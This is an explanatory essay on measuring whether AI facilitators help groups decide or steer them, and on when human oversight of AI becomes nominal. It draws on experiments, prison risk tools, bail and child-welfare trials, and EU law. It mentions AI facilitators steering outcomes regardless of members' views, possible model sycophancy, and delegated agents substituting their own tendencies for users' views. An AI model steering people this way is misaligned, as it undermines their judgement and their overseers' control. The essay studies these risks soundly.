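When an AI facilitator asks all the members what they know about both plans, Carla speaks up and plan B wins. The AI has reversed the decision, but the decision now depends on what Carla knows, because plan A would have won if she had said the supplier was sound. The AI in the hiring task probably worked similarly, since it drew out ratings it did not have.

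A different AI might ask only about the weaknesses of plan A. Carla would still speak up and plan B would still win. But if Ana knew of an equally serious problem with plan B, the group would never hear about it. This AI steers the group even though every fact in the discussion is true and comes from a member.

An AI could also find the news about the supplier online and announce it. The committee would be better informed, but Carla's knowledge would make no difference. Whether this is steering depends on what other AIs would have done. If any competent model would have reported the same news, the decision depends on the supplier's finances, but if only this one would have, it also depends on the committee's choice of AI.

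In all three meetings, the committee hears about the supplier and chooses plan B. To tell the meetings apart, we need to know what would have happened with different facts or a different AI.

### Measuring both in one experiment

An AI helps a group decide for itself when the outcome responds more to the participants' views and information than to the model and prompt, and it steers when the reverse is true. Researchers can measure both effects by randomising each set of inputs. Suppose they randomly give half of 800 groups private facts that favour plan A and the other half private facts that favour plan B. They also randomly assign each group one of three AI facilitators or none, so each of the eight combinations has 100 groups. The table shows invented percentages of groups that choose plan A in each combination.

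| Facilitator | Facts favour A | Facts favour B | Difference the facts make |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 40% | 8 points |
| Model 1, prompt to ask for unshared facts | 82% | 22% | 60 points |
| Model 2, same prompt | 78% | 26% | 52 points |
| Model 1, prompt to reach agreement quickly | 74% | 62% | 12 points |

When prompted to ask for unshared facts, model 1 makes groups 34 points more likely to choose plan A if the facts favour A, and 18 points less likely if they favour B. The AI's effect is large, but its direction depends on the members' facts, which now change the likelihood of choosing A by 60 points instead of 8. Replacing model 1 with model 2 changes the results by only 4 points. By this test, both models help the groups decide for themselves.

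With the prompt to reach agreement quickly, model 1 makes plan A 26 points more likely when the facts favour A and 22 points more likely when they favour B. This is steering, because the effect is nearly the same whatever the members know. When the facts favour B, changing only the prompt changes the likelihood of plan A by 40 points.

Like the hiring task, an experiment in which all the groups had facts favouring plan A would not reveal this, because it would show similar rises of 34 and 26 points. Even in the full experiment, a difference of less than about 14 points between two percentages could easily be due to chance.

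When a decision depends more on values than facts, researchers can survey people first and then randomly form groups with different mixes of opinion, because they cannot assign values at random.

A group's decision can depend strongly on its members even when an AI facilitator is steering it. For example, a facilitator that repeated only the chair's opinion would make the outcome depend heavily on one person. Researchers could detect this by changing the facts given to one member at a time. The outcome must also change in the right direction, because it would still depend on the members' facts if the facilitator always talked groups out of the better plan.

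Swapping models also cannot reveal a bias that all the models share. Comparing AI-assisted groups with unaided ones can reveal such a bias, but not whether it improves the decisions, because unaided groups have biases of their own.

### Deliberative polls as a standard

An outside standard could help with shared biases. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose judging AI influence by comparing it with the influence of deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. Participants discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and the organisers then survey them again.

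Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four US polls held between 2019 and 2023. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, for 10 minutes on average. The others chatted with it about travel.

About 44% of those who discussed a policy topic said the conversation had changed their views. Average opinion on the proposals tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls, both for US political issues (*p* = 0.02) and for rules about chatbots (*p* = 0.01). The researchers found no such pattern among people who talked about travel, but that group was only a third as large, so a weak pattern would have been easier to miss.

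The case for this standard is that people who disagree about taxes can still agree on a fair way to change someone's mind about them. Participants in a deliberative poll learn relevant facts and hear from people who disagree with them. If they change their minds, it is plausibly because they found reasons they accept. If an AI changes people's opinions in a similar way, that is some evidence that its influence is acceptable, and nobody has to decide first which policies are right.

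But the match is only in average direction. If a poll raises everyone's support for a proposal by half a point, an AI could produce the same average change by raising support by 3 points among half of the people and lowering it by 2 among the other half.

The experiment found signs of a milder difference of this kind. Deliberative polls can reduce polarisation, and in the earlier polls the standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After the AI conversations it rose by about 0.1, although this was not clearly different from the change in the control group (*p* = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but did not clearly narrow with the AI. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this. Another possible reason is that participants talked one-to-one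 with the AI and did not have to answer another person who disagreed.

The match also doesn't show why people changed their minds. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. They therefore don't want developers to train models to match the polls, and treat a mismatch as a reason to investigate. A mismatch might even mean the AI did something good, such as giving people important information that the poll's participants lacked. The polls are also imperfect, because someone must choose the experts and briefing materials, and a different sample of citizens might have changed their minds differently.

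The six models had similar effects on opinion, with no significant differences overall, although people rated some conversations as much more enjoyable or accurate than others. Kroner Dale and colleagues find the similarity encouraging. By the help-versus-steering test, the choice among these six models seems to matter little, at least for a short conversation. But the models might share a bias, and Hewitt and colleagues cite earlier evidence that different models' political biases are highly correlated. The match with the polls makes a large shared bias less likely on these topics, unless the polls are biased in the same direction.

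These results are only indirect evidence about AI facilitators. Committee members also respond to each other, so a facilitator could draw more attention to one person's argument or keep someone else's from coming up. A more direct test would be to assign AI facilitators to some groups in a deliberative poll and human facilitators to others.

### Reflecting before the discussion

An AI can also help people prepare for a discussion and then stay out of it. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested this with 1,173 people in 391 groups of three. Some people spent seven minutes talking with an AI instructed to stay neutral and keep its replies short. It helped them separate what they knew from what they were assuming, and consider how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, alone, or watched an unrelated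 video. Each group then had a text discussion about a US policy, such as police use of live facial recognition.

The researchers scored the discussions on a quality index that includes how well people justify their claims and whether they respect counterarguments. About 62% of the groups that prepared with the AI scored above the median group that watched the video, compared with the 50% expected if the AI made no difference. Writing alone had no detectable effect. The AI's benefit appeared mainly in groups whose members disagreed at the start. The other 88 groups showed no clear benefit, but that sample may be too small to detect a modest one.

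The same language model, Gemma 4, ran the reflection conversations and scored the discussions, so its scores may have favoured the kind of reasoning it had encouraged. The researchers checked the scores against another model and against human judgements of 108 messages, and report that the scores were reliable.

The AI affected the timing of people's opinion changes more than their size. Before the discussion, 30% of people who talked with the AI changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of those who wrote and 17% of those who watched the video. The video was unrelated to the policy, so the 17% may reflect how often people change such answers for no particular reason. By the end of the discussion, opinions had moved by an average of 0.73 points on a 7-point scale among people who had talked with the AI, 0.76 among those who had written and 0.79 among those who had watched the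 video.

Li and colleagues take these similar totals as evidence that the AI did not systematically steer people. The totals alone are weak evidence, because they would also be similar if the AI pushed everyone 0.7 points in one direction and people without it moved just as far in different directions. The direction of change did not differ between the three conditions, which is more reassuring.

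The experiment used one model with one prompt, so it cannot show how much the choice of AI matters. The researchers already formed most groups to include at least one supporter and one opponent of the policy. A follow-up could measure both human influence and steering by randomly varying which side had the majority and which model people talked with.

### Speaking up for a minority

People who are outnumbered by senior colleagues may stay silent even if an AI invites them to speak. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied this with 96 people in 24 groups. Each group had a majority of three "seniors" and a minority of one "junior".

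In one condition, an AI raised counterarguments to the majority's view every eight turns. In another, juniors could also send the AI private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. It mixed these with its own counterarguments so the seniors could not tell whether any came from a colleague.

The AI's own counterarguments improved the atmosphere and made people more satisfied. When the AI relayed private messages, juniors participated more, but they felt less safe expressing themselves and were less satisfied. More participation therefore does not prove that a system has helped the minority.

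When an AI relays juniors' messages without naming the source, it hides the fact that a colleague disagrees, and seniors may find it easier to dismiss an objection from an AI. Relaying may therefore fail to increase the juniors' influence, even though what the AI posts depends on their opinions. Lee and colleagues warn that such systems could obscure human dissent. Their research questions covered safety, engagement, satisfaction and mental workload, but not how much the juniors affected decisions. To measure that, researchers could randomly vary which option the junior has reason to favour and see how often the group's choice changes.

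An AI can also speak for people who are absent from a discussion. Xia, Wang and colleagues, in *Consensus or Diversity?*, used a Dutch survey of more than 12,000 people to build profiles of typical viewpoints. During discussions of climate policy, one AI argued from a viewpoint that the group lacked, while another summarised the discussion and looked for common ground. Two of four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned when they used the AI that sought common ground. Most groups became more moderate when they used the AI that added a missing viewpoint. Only 16 students took part, so these results are only suggestive.

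When an AI adds outside viewpoints, a group's decision can depend less on its members and more on which viewpoints the AI selects. A like-minded committee might still be wise to use such an AI if its decision affects people with other views. The help-versus-steering test can show whose views the outcome depends on, but it can't determine whether the outcome should depend on them.

### Is agreement the goal?

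Making agreement easier may be the wrong goal for an AI facilitator. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement an AI "generator of consensus" produces and whether that agreement is morally inclusive.

Volpe criticizes the Habermas Machine, which drafts group statements that members are likely to endorse. Its designers say they named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas because he proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that this misreads him. On this account, Habermas asks people to be open to agreement but does not require them to reach it, so a good discussion can end with people discovering that their positions are irreconcilable. The Habermas Machine treats agreement as a necessary outcome.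 Its users also write and rank in private, so they never have to defend their reasons to each other.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025) make a related objection in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*: "A mere addition of statements is no substitute for deliberation." For Habermas, they explain, people change their attitudes by exchanging reasons with others. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra adds that disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand each other's values, so a system that avoids friction may lose this benefit.

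Revel and Pénigaud see a use for AI summaries of what a group thinks, provided people can endorse or reject them after reflection, but they oppose making the summaries binding. Nobody can easily check how a language model weighed each person's opinion, whereas in an ordinary vote everyone can see that each ballot counts once.

Defenders of the Habermas Machine can reply that its users already rank, criticise and reject statements and that minority opinions gained weight after the critiques. Tessler and colleagues also treat the system as only one part of deliberation and assume that other people or systems will manage any live discussion.

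This reply shows that users can reject a particular statement, but it does not fully answer Palomo Hernández's objection that the process cannot end without an agreement. A ballot option for "no joint statement" would help. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes other remedies, including a line in each draft that names unresolved conflicts and a right for participants to challenge individual clauses. People from underrepresented groups would be allowed more challenges.

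Researchers could test whether an AI helps a group reach agreement or steers it there. They could form some groups of people with compatible opinions and others of people with conflicting ones, and allow every group to refuse a joint statement. If 90% of the compatible groups and 40% of the conflicting groups accept one, agreement depends heavily on what the members think. If the rates are 90% and 85%, the AI is producing agreement almost regardless of the members' views, perhaps by making the wording vague enough for anyone to sign.

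## When is human control only nominal?

Human control is nominal when people have formal authority over a decision but their judgement hardly ever affects it. Institutions often check for this by counting how often people depart from an AI's recommendations. In Catalonia's prisons, staff change a risk-assessment program's rating of a prisoner in between 1% and 5% of cases, according to an official there. Such a low rate could mean that staff approve whatever the program produces, or that they check its ratings and usually find them right. To tell which, we need to know what they do when the program is wrong and what they would have decided without it.

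### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a person oversees an AI effectively only if they meet four conditions. They must be able to change the system or its effects (causal power), know enough to see when and how to act (epistemic access), be able to choose an action and carry it through (self-control), and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions). On this account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the result, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

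Sterz and colleagues had in mind one person supervising a risky system, but a committee with an AI facilitator can also fail each of their conditions, even when every member still has a vote.

| Condition | How a committee could fail it and still vote |
|---|---|
| Causal power | All three options on the ballot are versions of plan A |
| Epistemic access | Members see only the AI's summary, which omits the supplier's debts |
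| Self-control | The vote is the fortieth item of a long evening, and nobody can concentrate |
| Fitting intentions | Members mainly want to finish on time |

A ballot with only three versions of plan A offers what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", which seem to give people influence but make no relevant difference, like a stop button that doesn't work. An unattractive option is still real, so if members could choose plan B by accepting a year's delay, they would have causal power even if they never used it.

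Measures that help meet one condition can make another harder to meet. Members who must explain their decisions may read more carefully. But if they have to write a report only when they reject the AI's draft, they may accept drafts they would otherwise have rejected.

The four conditions describe what people are able and willing to do. A committee could meet all four and approve every recommendation for ten years because they were all good. It would still have real control if it would have rejected a bad one.

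### Low override rates in public systems

In Catalonia's program, RisCanvi, prison staff interview prisoners every six months and answer 10 questions in the short version or 43 in the full one. A statistical formula then rates the risk that the prisoner will, for example, reoffend or break the terms of temporary leave. Staff use the ratings in decisions about leave, transfers and parole.

AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes Jordi Camps, a senior prison service official, as saying that the program's result matches that of the staff who validate it "in 95% of cases, if not more". He also told El País that staff change the rating in only 1% of cases (Pascual 2021, *RisCanvi*). Both figures come from remarks to journalists, not published statistics, and they may measure different things.

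Neither figure measures how often the program determines what happens to a prisoner. Staff can still release a prisoner with a high rating by shortening the leave or requiring an electronic tag. They also supply many of the answers the program uses to calculate its rating. A staff member who believes a prisoner is low-risk could answer a doubtful question favourably and never need to override the rating. The override rate would then understate how much the staff's judgement mattered.

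From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a profiling tool to decide who received which kind of help, according to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* The tool sorted people into three profiles, which held 2%, 65% and 33% of the unemployed, and the rules made it difficult to change someone's category, according to HIIG, a Berlin research institute. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes how the ministry also advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and its standard answers from the people they interviewed. The ministry presented this as a protection against abuse, but hiding the answers also kept the people most likely to notice a wrong one from seeing it. Under rules like these, a low override rate would be weak evidence that counsellors agreed with the tool.

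The rate at which people override an AI limits how many of its errors they can have corrected. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and people override it in 1%, they have corrected at most a tenth of its errors.

We can apply this roughly to RisCanvi using an audit, Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024). RisCanvi's full version rated 9.9% of people who did not violently reoffend as high-risk, and rated 72.3% of people who did violently reoffend as low- or medium-risk. If 5% of prisoners reoffend (the audit's approximate figure across the risks it studied), about 13 ratings in 100 are wrong. Staff who changed one rating in 100 could have corrected at most one of those 13.

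That doesn't mean the staff are careless, because nobody can know in advance who will reoffend. Carlos Castillo, a researcher who has studied RisCanvi, told Pascual that people given the same 43 answers predict reoffending about as well as the program does. If staff can't improve on the program's ratings, they have little reason to change them.

However, two equally good judges working separately would probably agree less often than 95% to 99% of the time. If each chose correctly between two ratings 80% of the time and their errors were unrelated, they would agree in only 68% of cases. Real agreement would be higher, because staff and the program use the same answers and many prisoners plainly belong in one category. Even so, such a close match suggests that staff usually start from the program's rating and look for a reason to change it, which could be sensible deference or habit.

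### Telling deserved agreement from rubber-stamping

The most useful extra evidence is how often people override the AI when it is wrong. Suppose two boards each receive 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 40 are wrong, and each board overrides 30.

| | Board 1 | Board 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 28 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 2 of 960 | 29 of 960 |
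| Final decisions that are correct | 98.6% | 93.2% |

Board 1 and Board 2 override the AI at the same rate, so an auditor who saw only that rate could not tell them apart. Board 1 corrects most of the AI's errors, but Board 2 overrides wrong recommendations no more often than correct ones and would make better decisions by approving every recommendation.

In many institutions, people never learn which of the AI's recommendations were wrong, or they learn years later. An auditor can test the board in the meantime by adding practice cases with planted errors, which should be about as hard to spot as the AI's real ones. If the board approves nearly all of these cases, its approval of a real recommendation is weak evidence that the recommendation was sound.

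It also helps to know what people thought before they saw the recommendation. Suppose a committee's private first judgements match the AI's in 96% of cases and its final decisions match in 97%. The AI can have changed few decisions, because the committee already agreed with it in most cases. If the first judgements match in only 75% of cases and the final decisions still match in 97%, the committee must have switched to the AI's answer in at least 22%. It may have been right to switch, so the auditor should also check whether those changes made its decisions more accurate.

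People's first judgements may understate how well they can judge alone. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) tested a program similar to RisCanvi on online participants, students and professionals, including some who use RisCanvi at work. Participants estimated a prisoner's risk. Most then saw the program's prediction and could revise their estimate, which they tended to move towards the program's. But people who were going to see a prediction made less accurate first estimates than a control group that was not. Portela and colleagues suggest that they may have put in less effort because they expected help. An institution could reduce this problem by withholding the AI's advice in a random share of cases, so that any first judgement might be the final one.

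The time people spend on a decision can show that they didn't review it carefully, but not that they did. The treatment boards in Catalonia's prisons made about 45,000 decisions on classification and leave in 2023, or about 870 a week in total. If a board heard 60 cases in a four-hour meeting, it would have four minutes for each, too little to read a long file for the first time. It might still decide well if one member had studied each file beforehand, so a record of time should include preparation.

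Overrides are harder to count when the AI is a facilitator, because it may never recommend anything. The nearest equivalents are how often members correct a summary, reopen an option the summary left out, or reject a draft statement. An auditor could deliberately leave something out of the summary of a practice meeting and see whether anyone notices.

### Can a requirement for oversight do harm?

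Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and related documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress that people keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concludes from earlier research that people cannot reliably provide any of these protections. They follow bad advice, often override good advice, and do not reliably improve with explanations or training. The requirement then reassures the public that a flawed algorithm is safe without making it safer.

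Green's clearest example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court relied on judges to use their discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that may never change a sentence. The court's claim about what the trial court would have done is also hard to verify, because people often don't notice that automated advice has influenced them.

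Green also criticises regulatory guidance that treats decisions as automated if people agree with an algorithm too often. An override target could do damage. With the 1,000 recommendations in the example above, a board told to override 10% would have to reject at least 60 correct ones.

A requirement for oversight can also shift the blame onto the person doing the overseeing. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. The operator's blame protects the system and those who chose it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

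A wrongful arrest in Detroit that Green describes is an example of nominal human control. Police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed the investigation. The detective and commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

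*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports a similar pattern. Participants rated how responsible a driver, an automated car and its manufacturer were for an accident, and they blamed drivers for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided. Committee members could be blamed in the same way if an AI's summary misled them and they had no practical way to check it. The record would show how they voted, but it might not show how the AI was chosen.

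Defenders of oversight reply that it fails mainly when institutions appoint a person and do nothing more. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (*Keeping an Eye on AI*, 2026) agree that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. They want institutions to assign the role explicitly, train people for it, document how it works and judge it by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe. They also propose several layers of oversight. For a committee, one person might compare the AI's summary with the discussion during the meeting. Someone else might review 50 meetings to see whose comments the AI tends to leave out, a pattern nobody could see in a single meeting. A compliance officer might have the power to suspend the AI.

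The design of an oversight task affects how useful the oversight is. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as focusing on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops had only about a dozen participants and did not measure whether these approaches caught more errors.

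There is also evidence that people can catch errors. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare program in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's mistakes. Berger and colleagues found that people whose own answer was right usually kept it when the AI was wrong. Green's conclusion that people cannot oversee algorithms is therefore too general, but it is a fair warning against assuming that they can.

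Green does not propose abandoning human review either. He wants an agency to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and then to obtain public approval, before adopting the algorithm. Gaube and colleagues also ask for evidence that oversight works, but Green would forbid the agency to use the algorithm until it has that evidence, which gives the agency a much stronger reason to collect it.

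### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Under the main exceptions, a person can still ask for a human to intervene.

Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European data protection authorities reject a literal reading of that word, which would let an institution avoid the article by having a clerk approve every result. Their guidance, which Green quotes, says that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", but it does not define a measurable threshold. Alejandro Huergo, a law professor, told AlgorithmWatch that Article 22 "has a big hole" for systems like RisCanvi, which inform officials without binding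 them. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed that hole in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. To apply that ruling, a court has to determine how much the outcome depends on the score.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or stop the system. The article therefore mainly concerns causal power and epistemic access, and does not require anyone to show that overseers catch errors in practice.

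Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these rules would apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively, at the latest. An institution should check the current consolidated text before relying on these dates.

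Neither article would normally cover a committee choosing between plans A and B, because Article 22 protects individuals from decisions about them and Article 14 applies only to uses that the Act classes as high-risk. For example, they probably don't apply to an AI that summarises a board's discussion of maintenance costs, though both could apply to one that evaluates candidates for a hiring panel.

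### Can people tell how much they decided?

An institution could find out when human control has become nominal by asking the people involved, if they can sense it. Douer and Meyer's quality-inspection experiments offer some evidence that they can, since people's ratings of their own contribution followed their measured ResQu share. But people's beliefs about their contribution also influenced how they behaved, so the match does not show that they were observing their influence accurately.

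*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) found that how responsible people feel can depend on whether they have a choice at all. In the study, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. The screen always showed six actions, of which an AI left six, four, two or one selectable. Participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all.

People who could select only one action felt less responsible for a crash than everyone else. They also felt that they knew less and had done less to cause it. The groups with two, four or six actions did not clearly differ. In every group, people rejected all the actions in at most a few per cent of decisions, so being able to reject them all apparently did not feel like much of a choice.

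In the last of the ten situations, every action led to a crash, yet people with several actions to choose from still felt more responsible than people with one. They may have been thinking partly of earlier crashes that they could have avoided. But if the feeling comes from having a choice rather than from affecting the outcome, a designer could produce it by adding a second, useless option. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to do this.

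People could also underestimate their influence. *Rethinking personhood and agency* argues that users may be too quick to hand responsibility to an AI, and so feel less responsible than they are. A committee that says "the AI recommended it" may have been free to choose otherwise. Feelings of responsibility are therefore an unreliable measure of influence, as feelings of inclusion were in the charity experiment.

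### When the members are absent

*Habermolt* describes a public platform that is hard to classify by any of these tests. An AI agent interviews its user, stores what it learns in a text file and then deliberates on the user's behalf. At intervals the user has set, the agent looks for open deliberations, joins those it judges it knows enough about, writes an opinion and ranks the proposed group statements. The user may not know that a particular deliberation exists.

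Users have considerable formal control. They can edit or withdraw an opinion at any time, and the platform recalculates the result. A weekly email shows them the recent action by their agent that another model judged most likely to misrepresent them. In Baum and Laux's terms, each user is a switch, because the process continues unless they step in.

Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform, only eight had ever revised one. Like a low override rate, this could mean either that the agents represent people well or that people aren't checking what the agents submit.

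The similarity of the agents' opinions gives some reason for concern. Within each deliberation, opinions that agents wrote on their own had an average text-embedding similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, although nearly all of the agents that wrote them had substantial notes about their users. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions.

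One explanation is that the model's own tendencies fill in what the user leaves unsaid, which would be steering. But the sample included only 33 opinions based on topic interviews, and similarly worded opinions can express different positions. People who agree to an interview on a topic may also have more distinctive views about it.

The platform further weakens the link by placing each newly proposed group statement in the middle of every earlier participant's ranking until their agent next reviews it. The result can therefore depend on rankings that neither the user nor the agent has considered. If a user corrects the agent's notes, the correction applies only to opinions the agent submits afterward.

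People can delegate a decision and still have more than nominal control over it. Someone who gives a colleague clear voting instructions before a holiday can influence a decision without attending the meeting, and a user's interview could work the same way. To test this, researchers could ask a random sample of users for their opinions and rankings before showing them what their agents had written. They could then replace the agents' contributions with the users' own and see whether a different statement won. They could also run a replay test with one view reversed in an agent's notes. If the result barely changed in either test, the first would suggest that the agents had represented their users well, but the second would suggest that the users' views hardly mattered.

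## How can influence be measured when a real group decides only once?

Researchers can rerun an AI on the same discussion with one comment changed, but they can't do the same with people, who remember the original discussion. A board or a citizens' assembly also has no control group, because nobody else faces the same decision in the same circumstances. When a group decides many similar cases, researchers can randomly choose the cases in which it sees the AI's advice. When a group decides only once, researchers have to combine several weaker measurements and still partly guess how its members would have reacted to a different AI.

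### Randomising cases in a courtroom

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release someone on a signed promise to return to court or to require a cash deposit (cash bail). The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores the person's risk of missing court or committing a new crime, and another formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The PSA is far simpler than a modern AI, but researchers could use the same study design with any system that gives recommendations.

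In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence and nobody else knew them in advance, so prosecutors could not choose which cases got a printout. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family, so the judge could have good reasons to reject a recommendation.

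*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 of these cases. The table, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how often the judge required cash bail.

| PSA's recommendation | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Release on a signed promise | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
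| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

The overall rate of cash bail hardly changed, because the recommendations moved the judge toward cash bail in some cases and away from it in others. The judge agreed with the PSA 69.9% of the time without seeing it and 75.5% of the time after seeing it. This difference of 5.6 points (standard error 2.0) is more than chance would usually produce, but the 75.5% alone would greatly overstate the tool's influence.

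These interim figures are from the first year of a 30-month trial. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final report, which gives the trial's overall effect.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

It is harder to tell whether the PSA made the decisions better. If the judge requires cash bail, nobody learns whether the person would have stayed out of trouble if released without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Committees face it too, because after choosing plan A they never find out how plan B would have turned out.

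Ben-Michael and colleagues show that random assignment solves part of the problem. Suppose researchers randomly divide 2,000 arrested people into two groups of 1,000, and the judge uses the tool for only one group. Without the tool, the judge releases 750 people on a promise, and 190 of them commit a new crime. With the tool, the judge releases 760, and 180 of them commit a new crime. Mistaken releases therefore fall by 10.

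We can't observe which demands for cash bail were unnecessary, but we can still work out how much their number changed. Because the groups were assigned at random, about the same number of people in each, *N*, would have stayed out of trouble if released. The judge therefore required cash bail unnecessarily in *N* − 560 cases without the tool and *N* − 580 with it. Whatever *N* is, the tool prevented 20 unnecessary demands for bail. Total errors fell by 30, although we don't know how many there were in either group.

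In the real data, the judge's error rate did not change significantly when the PSA was available. The calculation assumes that the arrested person does not know whether the judge saw the PSA, since knowing might affect their behaviour. It also assumes that seeing the PSA in one case does not change how the judge decides the next one, which is doubtful if judges learn from a tool.

The trial had no cases in which the PSA decided alone, so researchers can only estimate a range for its accuracy without a judge. That range was enough to show that the PSA alone would have required cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did. Ben-Michael and colleagues reached the same conclusion about Llama 3, an older language model, although no judge saw its advice. Records from one randomised trial can therefore help evaluate AIs that nobody used at the time.

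### Randomising cases for a team

The same design works for groups. In one Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly chose the households for which a team could see an algorithm's score. The score, from 1 to 20, predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. The trial included 4,681 children.

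Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). An index combining six types of hospital visit also improved slightly (*p* = 0.046). Hospital records existed whether or not a team had investigated, so the researchers could compare all the children.

The teams did not investigate more families overall, or more of the children with high scores. A count of how often they followed the score would have suggested that it had no influence. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score worked by directing the discussion to matters such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. If so, the better results depended on information that the teams had and the algorithm lacked.

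The trial also shows how to handle some practical problems. Households stayed in their original group when someone reported them again, because otherwise the families with the most reports would have been the most likely to have a score shown at some point. A temporary fault hid the score from workers in 11% of the cases assigned to have one, and the children in those cases did no better than the control group, which supports the view that the score itself made the difference. Grimon and Mills found no sign that children without scores did worse on days when more of the other cases had them, but their estimates were imprecise.

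### Five measurements for a single decision

Suppose a citizens' assembly of 100 people must choose between plans A and B. They sit at 20 tables of five, with an AI facilitator at every table. The organisers could take five measurements, each to answer a different question.

| Step | What it estimates | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Private vote before discussion | Where people start, and who later changes sides | Why they change |
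| Log of every AI message | What the AI did and when | Whether it affected anyone |
| Random assignment of tables to facilitator versions | The average effect of one version compared with another | What happened at a particular table |
| Reruns of the AI on altered inputs | How much its output depends on the members and on the model | How people would have reacted to a different output |
| Private vote after discussion | The result to compare across tables | What caused it |

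The first vote has to be private, or people may follow whoever speaks first. Taking this vote could also make people cling to their initial view, so the organisers could omit it at a few randomly chosen tables and check whether the outcomes there differ.

The log should contain everything needed to run the AI again, including its instructions, its settings, the exact model version and the discussion as it stood before each message. It should also record when the AI considered sending a message but didn't.

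For the third step, the organisers might give ten tables an AI facilitator that asks for unshared facts and give the other ten tables one that summarises. Adding tables without an AI would also show the effect of using one at all.

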